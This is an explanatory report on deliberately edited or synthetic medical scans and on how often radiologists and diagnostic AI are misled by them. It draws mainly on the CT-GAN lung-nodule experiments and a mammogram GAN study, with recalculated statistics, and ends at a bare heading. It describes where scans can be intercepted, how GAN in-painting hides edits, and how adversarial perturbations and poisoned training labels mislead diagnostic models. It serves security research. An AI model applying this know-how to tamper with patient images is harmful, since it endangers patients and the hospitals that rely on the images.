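# Manipulated medical scans: how often clinicians and diagnostic AI are misled

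## What is a manipulated scan, and what does it mean to be misled by one?

A manipulated scan is a medical image, such as an X-ray, CT or MRI, that someone has deliberately changed or fabricated so that it misrepresents the patient. The change may add a tumour to healthy lungs or remove one from diseased lungs. It may also be too small to see and intended to mislead the software that now analyses many scans alongside doctors. Since the late 2010s, researchers have shown such images to clinicians and run them through diagnostic AI models to count the errors.

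Scans are attractive targets because doctors often act on them without much other evidence. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, a paper on adding lung cancer to CT scans and removing it, point out that some lesions call for immediate surgery and others do not show up on any other test. The motives they list include insurance fraud, ransom, sabotage of a rival's research, murder, and frightening a political candidate out of a race. Altering a scan is an attack on data integrity, which means that data is free from unauthorized changes, whether accidental or deliberate. Hospitals have mostly worried about the theft of records, which breaches confidentiality. Kelly, Quinn and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence*, wrote that no attack of the kind in *CT-GAN* had yet happened outside research.

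### From the scanner to the report

When a patient has a chest CT, the scanner measures how much X-ray radiation passes through the body at many angles, and a computer turns those measurements into a stack of cross-sections that form a three-dimensional picture of the lungs. The technician's workstation sends the picture to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores the hospital's scans and delivers them to whoever reads them. The files follow DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images, and contain information about the patient and the scan along with the pixels. A companion system, the radiology information system, tracks scan orders and radiologists' reports.

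A copy of the scan may go from PACS to a diagnostic AI. *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Computational Tomographic Detection of Lung Nodules* describes an AI that runs on a server inside the hospital network. It receives the chest CT, marks suspected nodules (small round growths, some of which are cancers) and sends the marked images back for the doctor to open in the usual viewer. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built for a group of US hospitals, in which PACS sends abdominal CTs to a cloud server. The server returns coloured overlays of the liver and spleen to PACS for the radiologist to check, while the AI's measurements go straight to the reporting software, where a template inserts them into the report. The designers wanted the results ready within ten minutes of the end of the scan, before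 the radiologist first looked at it.

The AI reading is the finding, score or category that the clinician sees. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026) studied a tool whose AI reading gives the number of nodules and each one's lobe, diameter and volume. The chest X-ray software in *Clinical outcomes and actual consequence of lung nodules incidentally detected* attaches a second image to the original, with a contour map around the suspicious area and an abnormality score. The radiologist looks at the scan and the AI reading, then dictates a report, which goes to the doctor who ordered the scan.

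An intruder could change the image at several points on this path. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish data at rest (files on the PACS server, on a radiologist's own computer, or on a disc brought by the patient) from data in motion (files crossing the network or loading into the viewing program). Someone who controls the PACS server can reach every scan, but a single radiologist's computer gives access to only some of them. Kelly and colleagues mention two weak points in the AI reading: the transfer of scans to outside firms for analysis, and corrupted labels in the training data, which would build errors into a model before it was used on patients. The AI reading also travels back over a network as a file, so in principle an intruder could alter it on the way.

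Where someone alters a scan determines whether the AI, the radiologist or both receive the false image. If someone alters the CT before PACS copies it to the AI, both receive the false image and may well agree on the wrong answer. If someone alters it only on the radiologist's computer, the AI has already processed the true scan, and its reading may contradict what is on the screen. If someone alters only the copy that goes to the AI, the radiologist sees the genuine scan alongside a wrong AI reading.

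False structures can also appear without an attacker. Many scanners now use AI to clean up images taken at a low radiation dose. Qurashi (2026) warns in *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that at very low doses or strong settings, this step may suppress subtle findings or produce structures that do not exist. Such an image may harm the patient in the same way, but it does not count as a manipulated scan because nobody intended the harm.

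### Edited, synthetic and perturbed scans

An edited scan is a real patient's scan in which a finding has been added (injection) or erased (removal), while the rest of the anatomy stays recognisably that patient's. *MedForge* (2026), a dataset for forgery detection research, contains 30,000 genuine chest X-rays, brain MRIs and photographs of the retina, 30,000 healthy scans with implanted lesions, and 30,000 diseased scans with the lesions removed. A good edit can mislead both the clinician and the diagnostic AI because they receive the same false evidence.

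A synthetic scan is an image generated entirely by an AI model and shows no real patient. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study that used X-rays from ChatGPT and from RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator developed at Stanford. Viewed on its own, a synthetic scan can mislead both clinicians and AI, and the study's lead author fears uses such as a lawsuit over a fracture that never happened. A synthetic scan should be less likely to mislead clinicians inside a hospital. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that a radiologist who can open the patient's notes and earlier scans will notice if a scan shows an entirely different body.

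The border between edited and synthetic scans is not sharp. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* raises the possibility that someone could give an image generator their own normal chest X-ray and get back a version showing disease. The software may have redrawn every pixel, but the image still passes for that person's chest, so it could be used to deceive a doctor in the same way as an edited scan. The popular word "deepfake" covers both.

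Many of the edited scans in the experiments come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design introduced in 2014 that consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives either a generated image or a real one and outputs the probability that the image is real. Each round of training adjusts the discriminator to reduce its errors, then adjusts the generator to increase them. Over many rounds, the generated images come to resemble real ones more closely. The developers then discard the discriminator and keep the generator. To edit CT scans, Mirsky and colleagues used a variant that receives a piece of a scan with a gap in it and fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue. A generator trained on large nodules fills it with a nodule, and one trained on tissue without large nodules fills it with something harmless. Because the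 filling depends on its surroundings, it tends to avoid the cut airways and mismatched grain that reveal a tumour copied from one scan and pasted into another.

A diffusion model such as RoentGen learns, without using a discriminator, to remove noise that its developers have added to real images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps until a picture remains.

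Adversarial perturbations work differently, because their target is the diagnostic AI. The attacker computes small changes to the pixel values that push the model to a wrong output, while to a person the scan usually looks the same as before. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, which deals with digital images of tissue slides, finds possible entry points at nearly every stage from the glass slide to the final classification. The clinician's own view of the scan remains sound, so a perturbation can mislead her only through the AI reading. Zhou and colleagues expect experts to catch this easily, since the wrong output will not match what they see. That is a prediction about how clinicians behave, and it needs testing like any other. (The vocabulary in this field is loose. Zhou and colleagues call their own images "adversarial",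 but what they made were mammograms with cancerous tissue inserted or removed, in other words edited scans.)

The remaining case is a genuine scan with a wrong AI reading. A perturbation of the AI's copy or corrupted training data could cause this, but so could ordinary software error, without anyone tampering with the image. In one example from Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues, the AI reported an 8 mm nodule in the middle lobe of a woman's right lung, while the radiologist's report described a 9 mm nodule in the upper lobe as the one that mattered. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review article, also distinguishes software that misreads a real image from an image that is itself synthetic. When the scan is genuine, a clinician can check the AI's reading against it. The danger is automation bias, which means following a machine's advice instead of examining the evidence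 oneself, including when the advice is wrong.

### Two meanings of "fooled"

Suppose someone adds a fake tumour to a healthy man's chest CT. The radiologist finds it, measures it, describes its ragged edge and recommends a biopsy. Her report describes the image accurately, but her diagnosis is wrong because the man has no tumour. Her skill does not prevent the error and may even make it more likely, since a careless colleague could overlook the tumour and give the right diagnosis by accident.

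"Fooled" can mean that a reader did not notice the fake or that she misdiagnosed the patient, and either can happen without the other. The careless colleague noticed nothing but still diagnosed the patient correctly. A radiologist may also suspect tampering and still not know what the real lungs look like, especially if the tampering removed something.

A hypothetical example makes the measures easier to distinguish. A radiologist diagnoses 200 chest CTs without being warned that half have been edited. The experimenters then tell her that some were fake and ask her to review the scans again, labeling each one genuine or fake.

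| Scans (invented counts) | Number | She diagnoses cancer | She later labels the scan fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, patient has cancer | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Genuine, patient has no cancer | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Cancer injected, patient has none | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Cancer removed, patient has it | 50 | 10 | 10 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the reader diagnoses with it. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader correctly clears. On the genuine scans, she diagnoses 45 of the 50 people with the disease and clears 45 of the 50 without it, so her sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, which is good by the usual standards.

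The misdiagnosis rate is the share of manipulated scans on which the diagnosis is wrong for the real patient. She finds cancer in 45 healthy people and misses it in 40 sick ones, so her misdiagnosis rate is 85 out of 100, or 85%. The detection rate is the share of manipulated scans that she labels fake, which is 40 out of 100, or 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine scans that she labels fake, which is 15 out of 100, or 15%. A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a reader who calls every scan fake will catch all the fakes.

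Some studies combine the last two measures into a single accuracy figure, the share of all scans labeled correctly. This radiologist labeled 125 of 200 scans correctly, or 62.5%, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin. A newspaper could accurately report either that fakes misled her 85% of the time or that she told real scans from fake ones 62.5% of the time.

Studies also differ in whether and how they measure misdiagnosis. Mirsky and colleagues score their readers against the patient's true condition. If the attack removed a cancer and the radiologist calls the lungs clear, that counts as a missed cancer, however clear the scan looks. A synthetic scan has no patient, so a diagnosis cannot be checked this way. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that the study in RSNA's press release did measure diagnostic accuracy on the fakes, separately from whether readers could tell real from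 fake. Accuracy there can only mean describing the image correctly, and a reader who correctly describes a fabricated fracture may well have believed it was real. Zhou and colleagues did not ask for a diagnosis. Their readers labelled each mammogram real, not real or unsure, on the assumption that a radiologist who recognises a fake will not base a diagnosis on it. That seems reasonable, but their study measures detection and cannot give a misdiagnosis rate.

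### Blind and informed reading

It also matters whether readers are warned beforehand that some scans are manipulated (informed reading) or not (blind reading). Blind reading is closer to ordinary work, where a radiologist is looking for disease and has no reason to suspect the file, so it suits measuring misdiagnosis. It is a poor way to measure detection, because asking readers whether a scan is fake alerts them that it might be.

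Researchers get round this by running the two in sequence. Mirsky and colleagues had three radiologists diagnose 80 CT scans without telling them the real purpose, then explained the attack and asked them to identify the real, fake and removed nodules in 20 more. In the X-ray study, according to Radiology Business' *Both radiologists and AI struggle to identify 'deepfake' X-rays*, readers first judged image quality and gave a diagnosis, and only then learned that synthetic images were present. At the end of the blind part, the researchers asked readers whether anything had seemed unusual. This measures the percentage of readers who became suspicious, which can't be compared with a percentage of scans.

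Papers also use "blinded" in a looser sense. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the readers were blinded in that they did not know which mammograms were fake. But one of their three possible answers was "this is not a real mammogram image", so they would soon have suspected that some were fake, which makes their task much closer to informed reading.

Detection rates also depend on whether researchers count by nodule or by patient. In their blind trial, Mirsky and colleagues removed cancer from 30 scans, erasing 61 nodules in total, and calculated the rates both ways. A radiologist who finds one of a patient's two tumours scores 50% by nodule and 100% by patient. The rate also depends on whether researchers count an "unsure" label as a miss, count it as half a success or leave it out.

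## How often did radiologists misdiagnose CT scans with cancer added or removed?

In the best-known experiment on edited scans, three radiologists misdiagnosed 99% of those with cancer added and 94% of those with cancer removed. Mirsky and colleagues report the experiment in *CT-GAN*, where they also tested a diagnostic AI on the edited chest CTs. The paper gives other percentages for the same readings, and the 94% does not match its results table. A recount lowers the removal figure by a few points, but the radiologists still gave the wrong diagnosis in about nine out of ten readings or more for both kinds of edit before anyone warned them.

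### How the software replaces a block of lung

CT-GAN fills gaps in a scan by in-painting, the same idea photo-editing programs use to remove people from pictures. A lung CT can contain more than 157 million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, but the GANs of the time could handle only about two million pixels. Mirsky and colleagues therefore worked on one small cube at a time, about 1/4,800 of such a scan. Their software cuts out the cube, blanks its centre, uses the generator to fill the gap and puts the cube back. The rest of the scan is unchanged, so it still shows the right patient's body.

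The outer part of the cube makes the result match the surrounding tissue. Lung cancers usually grow attached to something, such as the chest wall or an airway, and a radiologist would be suspicious of one that was attached in the wrong way. Both networks receive the tissue around the gap, so during training the discriminator learns to reject a nodule that looks realistic by itself but does not belong in that spot.

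The training scans came from a public collection of 888 chest CTs in which radiologists had marked the nodules. The generator that added nodules learned from 169 nodules between 10 and 16 mm across. The generator that removed them learned from 867 specks less than 3 mm across, all from scans in which the radiologists had found no nodules. Most nodules under 8 mm are benign, while larger ones may be cancer, and several large ones in the same patient raise the risk further. The added nodules are therefore large enough to worry a radiologist, while removals leave nothing large enough to cause concern.

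The same choice of training data limits the experiment's findings. CT-GAN produces only solitary pulmonary nodules, which are round masses, but lung cancer takes other forms too. The injection generator's training examples of cancer were also chosen by nodule size, which is a good warning sign but not a biopsy diagnosis.

The team also tried CycleGAN, a GAN that translates a whole image from one type into another (healthy to diseased, for instance), but could not get it to produce realistic cancers in three dimensions. The GAN that worked alters a scan in milliseconds, which is fast enough to change it between the scanner and the radiologist's screen. The team showed in a working hospital, with permission, that they could intercept scans on that part of the network.

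### The blind trial

The three radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience. Each diagnosed 80 complete chest CTs: 30 with cancer injected, 30 with cancer removed and 20 genuine. A deep-learning model for lung cancer screening analysed the same scans.

Three radiologists each read scans from 30 patients with injected cancers and 30 with removed cancers, giving 90 readings of each kind. In 89 of the 90 readings of injected cancers, the radiologist diagnosed cancer in a patient who had none, a misdiagnosis rate of 98.9%. Mirsky and colleagues attributed the one exception to human error, since the radiologist had overlooked the nodule rather than suspected it was fake.

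According to the results table, the three radiologists missed the cancer in 81 of the 90 readings of scans with cancer removed, or 90%. The miss rate was higher when counted by nodule. The team had erased 61 nodules, giving the three radiologists 183 chances to report one, and they missed 174, or 95.1%. The counts are consistent because the radiologists reported nine nodules, one in each of the nine readings where they detected cancer.

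In at least one of the cases counted as caught, the radiologist had mistaken a trace of the edit for a tumour. The editing software had added too much noise while hiding its changes, and the radiologist took the resulting haze for a "ground-glass" cancer, a type that appears on CT as a cloudy patch. The reading counted as correct because the patient did have cancer, though it was a different tumour.

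The percentages for injection and removal are similar, but they measure different things. An injected nodule attracts attention, and the radiologist will measure it, scroll through it and look at how it joins the tissue around it, so the fake has to look real under close study by an expert. A removal only needs to leave lung that looks ordinary, and a radiologist who passes over ordinary-looking lung is doing the job properly. The 90% for removals therefore measures how cleanly the software erased the nodules, not the radiologists' skill.

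Radiologists may also miss small flaws in an edited scan because of inattentional blindness, in which people searching for one thing often fail to notice another in plain view. Mirsky and colleagues cite *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013), in which most of the radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a picture of a gorilla inserted into the CT, which is much more conspicuous than a patch of odd grain.

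The radiologists later agreed that all the patients with cancers added to their scans needed follow-up, and that about a third needed surgery or a biopsy immediately. Following that advice would have meant invasive procedures on healthy lungs. A biopsy would presumably find no cancer, but the patient would already have been exposed to its risks.

A follow-up scan may fail to expose tampering. Doctors usually order another CT when they find a large nodule, because growth is a strong sign of cancer. An unaltered second scan would not show an injected nodule, but an attacker who still had access to the scans could alter that one too. Mirsky and colleagues found that they could make an injected nodule appear to grow between scans, although they left this feature out of the version they tested. If an attacker has erased a patient's cancer, there may be no second scan, because a clear result gives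 the doctor no reason to order one.

### Why the paper contains several sets of percentages

*CT-GAN* reports two sets of misdiagnosis rates. For the blind trial, the introduction gives 99% for scans with cancer added and 94% for scans with cancer removed, while the results section gives 99.2% and 95.8%. For the informed trial that followed, the introduction gives 60% and 87%, and the results section gives 70% and 90%. The paper does not explain the difference, but the lower figures fit an average over the three radiologists alone, and the higher ones fit an average that includes the AI as a fourth reader that was wrong on every edited scan.

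| Trial and type of edit | Published rate that fits the radiologists alone | Published rate that fits the radiologists plus the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, cancer injected | 99% (89 of 90) | 99.2% (119 of 120) |
| Blind, cancer removed | 94% (85 of 90) | 95.8% (115 of 120) |
| Informed, cancer injected | 60% (9 of 15) | 70% (14 of 20) |
| Informed, cancer removed | 87% (13 of 15) | 90% (18 of 20) |

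The counts in brackets are reconstructions, but all eight percentages fit them, which would be very unlikely if the explanation were wrong. Including the AI hardly changes the average in the blind trial but changes it a lot in the informed trial, where the AI should be left out because warning the radiologists has no effect on software. The better figures for how warned clinicians performed are therefore 60% and 87%.

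The figures for blind removals also conflict, because the percentages imply that radiologists missed 85 of 90 cancers and the AI missed all 30, while the results table lists 81 and 26, or 107 of 120 combined (89.2%). The introduction gives the AI's error rate as 100%, which matches the table for injections, but the table gives 87% for removals. The paper doesn't include enough information to tell which count is right.

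Other versions of the paper do not settle the question. In an early draft, Mirsky and colleagues reported that the radiologists and the AI had accepted every injected cancer and that the radiologists had missed 96% of the removed ones, but they noted in a footnote that the evaluation was still going on. In the abstract on the website of USENIX Security, the conference that published the paper, they give no rates and write only that the radiologists and the AI were "highly susceptible to the attack".

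For scans with cancer removed, the best figure for the misdiagnosis rate is probably 90%, counted by patient. It comes from listed counts and is the lowest of the candidate figures, so quoting it does not overstate the result. For scans with cancer added, every version of the rate rounds to 99% or 100%.

A larger collection of edited scans lends some support to the result for the AI. *M3Dsynth* (2023) is a dataset of more than 8,000 lung CTs in which three generative models, including GANs and diffusion models, had added or removed nodules. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, these edits can also mislead automated diagnosis systems. This is to be expected, because software trained only to find nodules is working correctly when it reports one that appears in the image.

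### What changed when the radiologists knew

In the informed trial of 20 scans by Mirsky and colleagues, radiologists who had been warned accepted injected cancers as real in 9 of 15 readings (60%), down from 99% without the warning. The warning made little difference for removals, which they still misdiagnosed 87% of the time. Each rate in this trial comes from only 15 readings, so a single answer changes it by almost seven percentage points. The large drop for injections therefore means more than the small one for removals.

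Radiologists who have been warned about tampering can more easily catch an added cancer than a removed one, because they can examine the edges and grain of a visible nodule to judge whether it is genuine. To find a removal, they have to search both lungs in full for a place where a nodule is missing.

The radiologists had 30 chances to spot an erased nodule and caught two, a detection rate of 7%. In another 23 cases nothing had been removed, but they reported a removal in five, a false alarm rate of 22%. Five of their seven reports of an erased cancer were therefore wrong, which is too many for a hospital to call patients back on the strength of such reports.

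The paper's 39% figure for removals in this trial is the radiologists' average accuracy, not the share of removals they found. It also includes genuine tissue that they correctly did not flag. Answering "nothing removed" every time would have been right in 23 of the 53 cases, or 43%. The radiologists also rated their confidence in their answers as low, so they seem to have known that they were close to guessing.

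The team also tested one radiologist on ten fakes made without AI, by using image-editing software to copy a tumour from one scan and paste it into another. The radiologist caught all ten but also called three genuine scans fake, so some of that success may reflect a readiness to label scans as fake. In the informed trial, radiologists recognised only 40% of injected cancers. In-painting appears to remove much of the mismatched grain that makes pasted tumours detectable, though a test with one reader and ten fakes is too small to measure the effect.

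News coverage overstated how well the radiologists did in the informed trial. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *AI malware deceives radiologists with fake tumors on CT* (2019) that, once warned, they could identify only 40% of the altered scans. That figure is correct for the injections, but the published rates imply 8 catches in 30 readings, or 27%, when the removals are included. AuntMinnie also wrote that the radiologists had misdiagnosed nearly all of 70 scans. The blind trial contained 60 edited scans, so the number 70 makes sense only if it includes the ten from the informed trial, on which they did somewhat better. *M3Dsynth*, a research paper, incorrectly describes the CT-GAN collection as 100 tampered images. That total covers both trials and includes the genuine scans.

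### Later tests of edited CT and MRI

Several later reader studies come from research on training AI to find tumours, not from research on attacks. Labelled examples are scarce, so researchers insert artificial tumours into real scans and train the AI on those. To check that the artificial tumours look right, they run a "visual Turing test", in which experts see a mixture of real and artificial tumours and label each one as real or artificial.

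Readers in these tests know that some tumours may be fake, and the tests measure how well they detect them. Every scan in the main CT tests contains a real or synthetic tumour, so the experts never have to decide whether a patient has cancer, and the tests cannot produce a misdiagnosis rate to compare with the 99%. The fair comparison is with CT-GAN's informed trial, in which radiologists mistook 60% of the injected cancers for real ones.

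*How to Fool Radiologists with Generative Adversarial Networks?* (2017) tested radiologists on generated lung nodules before CT-GAN did. Two radiologists viewed grids of 36 nodules, knowing that each grid might be all real, all fake or mixed. According to Mirsky and colleagues, they could not reliably tell the nodules apart. But the study's researchers had chosen high-quality examples, and each nodule appeared as a small 2D image cut out of its surroundings, so the radiologists could not see what it was attached to, which is one of the best ways to judge a nodule.

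Later tests gave radiologists more information, but they still mistook many of the fakes for real. *Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis* (2024) describes one of the largest tests. Four radiologists, from junior to senior, each labelled 240 three-dimensional CTs for each of three organs, half with real tumours and half with synthetic ones. They made 2,880 readings in 144 hours, or three minutes per scan. Two of the four recognised fewer than 40% of the synthetic tumours in each organ. Even where the results were better, the radiologists mistook nearly half of the synthetic tumours for real ones.

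*Analyzing Tumors by Synthesis* (2024), a survey of the field, reports smaller tests with similarly varied results. In one, 64.5% of the synthetic tumours passed as real. In another, with 60 scans per organ, one radiologist judged nearly all the synthetic tumours to be real, while a second identified nearly half as synthetic.

*FreeTumor* (2025) had the largest panel, with 13 board-certified radiologists judging 90 CT tumours of five types, 45 real and 45 synthetic. A synthetic tumour passed if more than half the panel judged it real, and 28 of the 45 (62%) passed. This figure counts tumours rather than individual readings, so a tumour that deceived seven radiologists counts the same as one that deceived all 13. It is also less impressive than it sounds, because about half of the synthetic tumours would have passed if all 13 radiologists had decided by coin toss.

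How researchers treat "unsure" answers can substantially change the detection rate. In *Label-Free Liver Tumor Segmentation* (2023), two professionals examined 20 CTs with real liver tumours and 30 of healthy livers with synthetic ones, and could answer real, synthetic or unsure. The study excluded unsure answers and reported that the first reader mistook 72.4% of the synthetic tumours for real, while the senior reader, who had 15 years of experience, mistook 36.8%. The only whole numbers out of 30 or fewer that give these percentages are 21 of 29 and 7 of 19, which would mean the senior reader was unsure about 11 of the 30 fakes and identified 12 as synthetic. That is a detection rate of 40% if "unsure" counts as a miss, and 63% if it is excluded. The first reader would have identified eight, a lower rate by either measure.

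The senior reader's lead suggests that experience helps, but other results are less clear. In *CAFusion* (2025), two radiologists judged 385 lymph nodes from the area around the rectum, about half of them synthetic nodes placed in real images. The radiologist with five years of experience labelled 57.7% correctly and the one with more than ten years 61.0%, a difference of about 13 nodes. (The 57.7% figure is inconsistent with the paper's detection and false alarm rates, which imply that both readers scored at least 59%.) Two readers per study are too few to separate the effect of experience from individual talent, and none of the radiologists in CT-GAN had more than seven years of experience.

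| Study | Readers | Images | Synthetic taken for real | Real taken for synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Label-Free Liver Tumor Segmentation* | 2 | 50 liver CTs | 72.4% and 36.8%, leaving out "unsure" | not given here |
| *Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis* | 4 | 240 CTs for each of three organs | over 60% for two readers | under 10% |
| *FreeTumor* | 13 | 90 CT tumours | 62% by majority of the panel | not given here |
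| *CAFusion* | 2 | 385 lymph nodes | about 39% to 42% | about 38% to 40% |

The last column explains some of the variation in the one before it. The radiologists in *Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis* rarely called a real tumour synthetic, and two of them rarely called anything synthetic. Those in *CAFusion* were much readier to call a node synthetic, so they caught more fakes but also mislabelled more real nodes. A study can therefore report a low detection rate because its fakes are convincing or because its readers hesitate to call a scan fake. Radiologists in ordinary practice presumably hesitate even more, since they have no reason to suspect the file.

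This reluctance to call images synthetic was strongest in an MRI test of pituitary tumours, which grow in a small gland at the base of the brain. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, a GAN converted patients' standard MR images into three other types of MR image, and two experienced neuroradiologists judged 50 images of each type, half of them real. They recognised 19.3% of the synthetic images and called 16.7% of the real ones synthetic, so they barely distinguished the two. The conversions were meant to show the patient's actual tumour, so the test provides little evidence about whether a radiologist would spot a tumour that didn't belong there. Mirsky and colleagues injected tumours into MRIs of healthy brains, but only as an illustration, and both of their trials used lung CTs.

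The later tests in the table all added something to scans. None tested whether readers could find an erased lesion, the task on which CT-GAN's radiologists did worst even after a warning, and none repeated the blind trial. The materials for repeating it are easy to obtain. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Deepfakes* (2020) contains the 80 scans from the blind trial and the 20 from the informed one, with a table locating each real, injected or removed cancer. *M3Dsynth* has thousands more scans, some of them made with diffusion models that came after CT-GAN, although its creators intended them for testing detection software.

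## How well do clinicians spot edited mammograms and chest X-rays?

In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, five breast radiologists recognised between 29% and 71% of the edited mammograms, and most of the radiologists also labelled some genuine mammograms as fake. Some of the edits erased cancers, a type of edit that the later CT tests left out. In two smaller experiments, one on mammograms and one on chest X-rays, readers also had to give a diagnosis, so the results provide some evidence on misdiagnosis.

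In all three experiments, a neural network redrew the whole image, whereas CT-GAN fills one small gap. Redrawing can leave flaws anywhere in the picture, so a reader may be able to recognise a fake without finding where the tumour used to be.

### How the edits affected the AI

Zhou and colleagues used 4,346 mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. They trained an AI to tell images with cancer from those without. They also trained two generators, one to insert cancerous tissue into clean mammograms and the other to remove it from diseased ones.

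The AI performed poorly even on genuine test images, finding 44 of 74 cancers (59.5%) and clearing 319 of 364 images without cancer (87.6%). When the researchers gave it edited versions of the 363 images it had classified correctly, it misdiagnosed the patient in 251 of them (69.1%). It missed the cancer in 42 of the 44 images from which the software had removed it (95.5%) and reported cancer in 209 of the 319 images into which the software had inserted it (65.5%).

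Removing cancers misled the AI more often than inserting them, and much of the difference arose because the AI tended to under-report cancer in general. It classified edited images much as it classified genuine images of the same appearance. It reported 65.5% of inserted cancers and 59.5% of genuine ones, and it cleared 95.5% of images with the cancer removed and 87.6% of genuinely clean images.

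Another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), suggests that the edited images were easier to classify than the genuine ones. AUC is the probability that a reader, human or machine, gives a higher cancer score to a random image with cancer than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When the researchers labeled each edited image by what it appeared to show, the AI's AUC was 0.94 on edited images, compared with 0.82 on genuine ones.

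A likely reason is that the discriminator started as a copy of the diagnostic AI, so the generators learned what that particular AI responds to. An attacker without such a copy might have less success. Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings apply only to the one AI they tested.

### Five radiologists and five sessions

The five readers were four attending radiologists, with 14, 13, 12 and 7 years in breast imaging, and a fellow with less than a year. They looked at one mammogram at a time, labelled each one real, not real or unsure, and could not go back to earlier images. The images had less than a third of the pixels of the original mammograms, because GANs become unstable at full size.

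In the first session, the readers looked at 100 mammograms that they knew were genuine, to get used to the reduced resolution. In the second, they labelled another 100 genuine mammograms without knowing whether any were fake. The third session was the main test, with 436 mammograms, about half of them edited. The fourth was a training session, and the fifth repeated the main test with 440 new images.

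| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Genuine images recognised, no fakes present | Genuine images recognised, before training | Genuine images recognised, after training | Edited images recognised, before training | Edited images recognised, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 (14) | 89% | 94% | 85% | 29% | 30% |
| Reader 2 (13) | 60% | 65% | 49% | 51% | 65% |
| Reader 3 (12) | 92% | 100% | 97% | 35% | 51% |
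| Reader 4 (7) | 60% | 94% | 95% | 71% | 70% |
| Reader 5 (under 1) | 53% | 61% | 65% | 44% | 27% |

These figures count "unsure" as a wrong answer, but the readers chose it for at most 6% of the images in any session.

In the second session, every mammogram was genuine, yet Readers 2 and 4 each labelled 40% of them fake, and Reader 5 failed to recognise 47% as real. Apparently, being able to answer "not real" was enough to make them suspicious. Reader 4 recognised 94% of the genuine images once fakes were mixed in, up from 60%, although nobody told her which of her answers were right. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the readers learned what the fakes looked like as they went along. If so, a warning without examples could make some radiologists doubt a large share of their genuine scans.

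In the main test, experience did not predict who would spot the fakes. The radiologist with 14 years of experience recognised the fewest, and the one with seven years recognised the most. Taking longer did not help either. Reader 4 was the fastest, at about seven seconds per image, and had the highest accuracy over all images (82%). Readers 2 and 5 were the slowest, at about 14 and 19 seconds, and had the lowest accuracy (58% and 53%).

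On average, the readers detected 43% of the images with cancer removed and 46% of those with cancer inserted. In CT-GAN's informed trial, by contrast, radiologists who had been warned found only 7% of the erased nodules. This may be because they had to locate each erasure, while the mammogram readers only had to sense that something was wrong with the image. Only 38 of the 221 edited mammograms had a cancer removed, so the figure for removals is less certain and the headline range of 29% to 71% mostly reflects insertions.

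That range also covers only how often the experts detected edited images. UPMC (2021), the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's announcement of the study, presented it as their accuracy in judging whether images were authentic, but their accuracy across edited and genuine images ranged from 53% to 82%.

The readers never gave a diagnosis, and Zhou and colleagues list the effect on diagnosis as a question for future research. Some of the trade press went further and described the result as a failure of diagnosis. Jercich, in *Diagnostic AI may be vulnerable to cyberattacks, UPMC study shows*, wrote that the fakes had led human experts "to draw incorrect conclusions". Health Imaging's *Staged cyberattack altering mammography images deceives both AI and radiologists* warned that such attacks could cause human readers to make "an incorrect diagnosis".

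### What the side-by-side training changed

The researchers prepared 100 sets of three images for the training session. Each set contained a genuine mammogram, its edited version, and an image showing only the differences between them. The readers studied the sets on their own, without any explanation, and finished in 19 to 32 minutes.

Only Reader 3 clearly improved after training. She recognised 51% of the edited images, up from 35%, and still recognised 97% of the genuine ones. Reader 4's totals hardly changed, although she caught more removals (84%, up from 68%) and slightly fewer insertions. Reader 1 spotted no more fakes than before and recognised fewer genuine images. Reader 5, the fellow, got worse at the main task and labelled genuine mammograms as fake more often than edited ones.

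Reader 2's results show why a higher detection rate can be misleading. After training, she recognised 65% of the edited images, up from 51%, but her false alarm rate also rose, from 35% to 51%. She had become more willing to call any image fake and was no better at telling edited images from unedited ones.

| What the image showed | Labelled fake by Reader 2 before training | Labelled fake by Reader 2 after training |
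|---|---|---|
| Inserted cancer | 53% | 72% |
| Genuine cancer | 36% | 69% |
| Cancer removed | 39% | 32% |
| Genuinely no cancer | 35% | 47% |

After training, her labels depended more on whether an image showed cancer than on whether it was edited. She called about 27 of the 39 genuine cancer images fake. A radiologist who did that at work might dismiss real tumours, and this could harm far more patients than a rare attack would. Reader 1 had the same problem to a lesser degree. The share of genuine cancer images she recognised as genuine fell from 94% to 72%.

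The five readers' average accuracy was about 64% both before and after training, but Zhou and colleagues write that the training helped the four more experienced readers recognise fakes with little or no drawback. They also argue that hospitals could tolerate some false alarms, because checking a genuine image is less harmful than missing an attack. Hospitals may be able to tolerate the false alarms from Reader 3, who doubted 3% of genuine images, but Reader 2 would have sent half of her genuine mammograms for checking.

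The experiment does not establish whether training works, because it had no comparison group that skipped the training. Practice or tiredness could account for some of the changes. The researchers think their simple method may not have been the best one, especially for less experienced readers, and they still expect a better course to be useful. For instance, a course could tell readers after each answer whether they were right, which would at least discourage them from treating every tumour as suspicious.

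### Resolution and visible flaws

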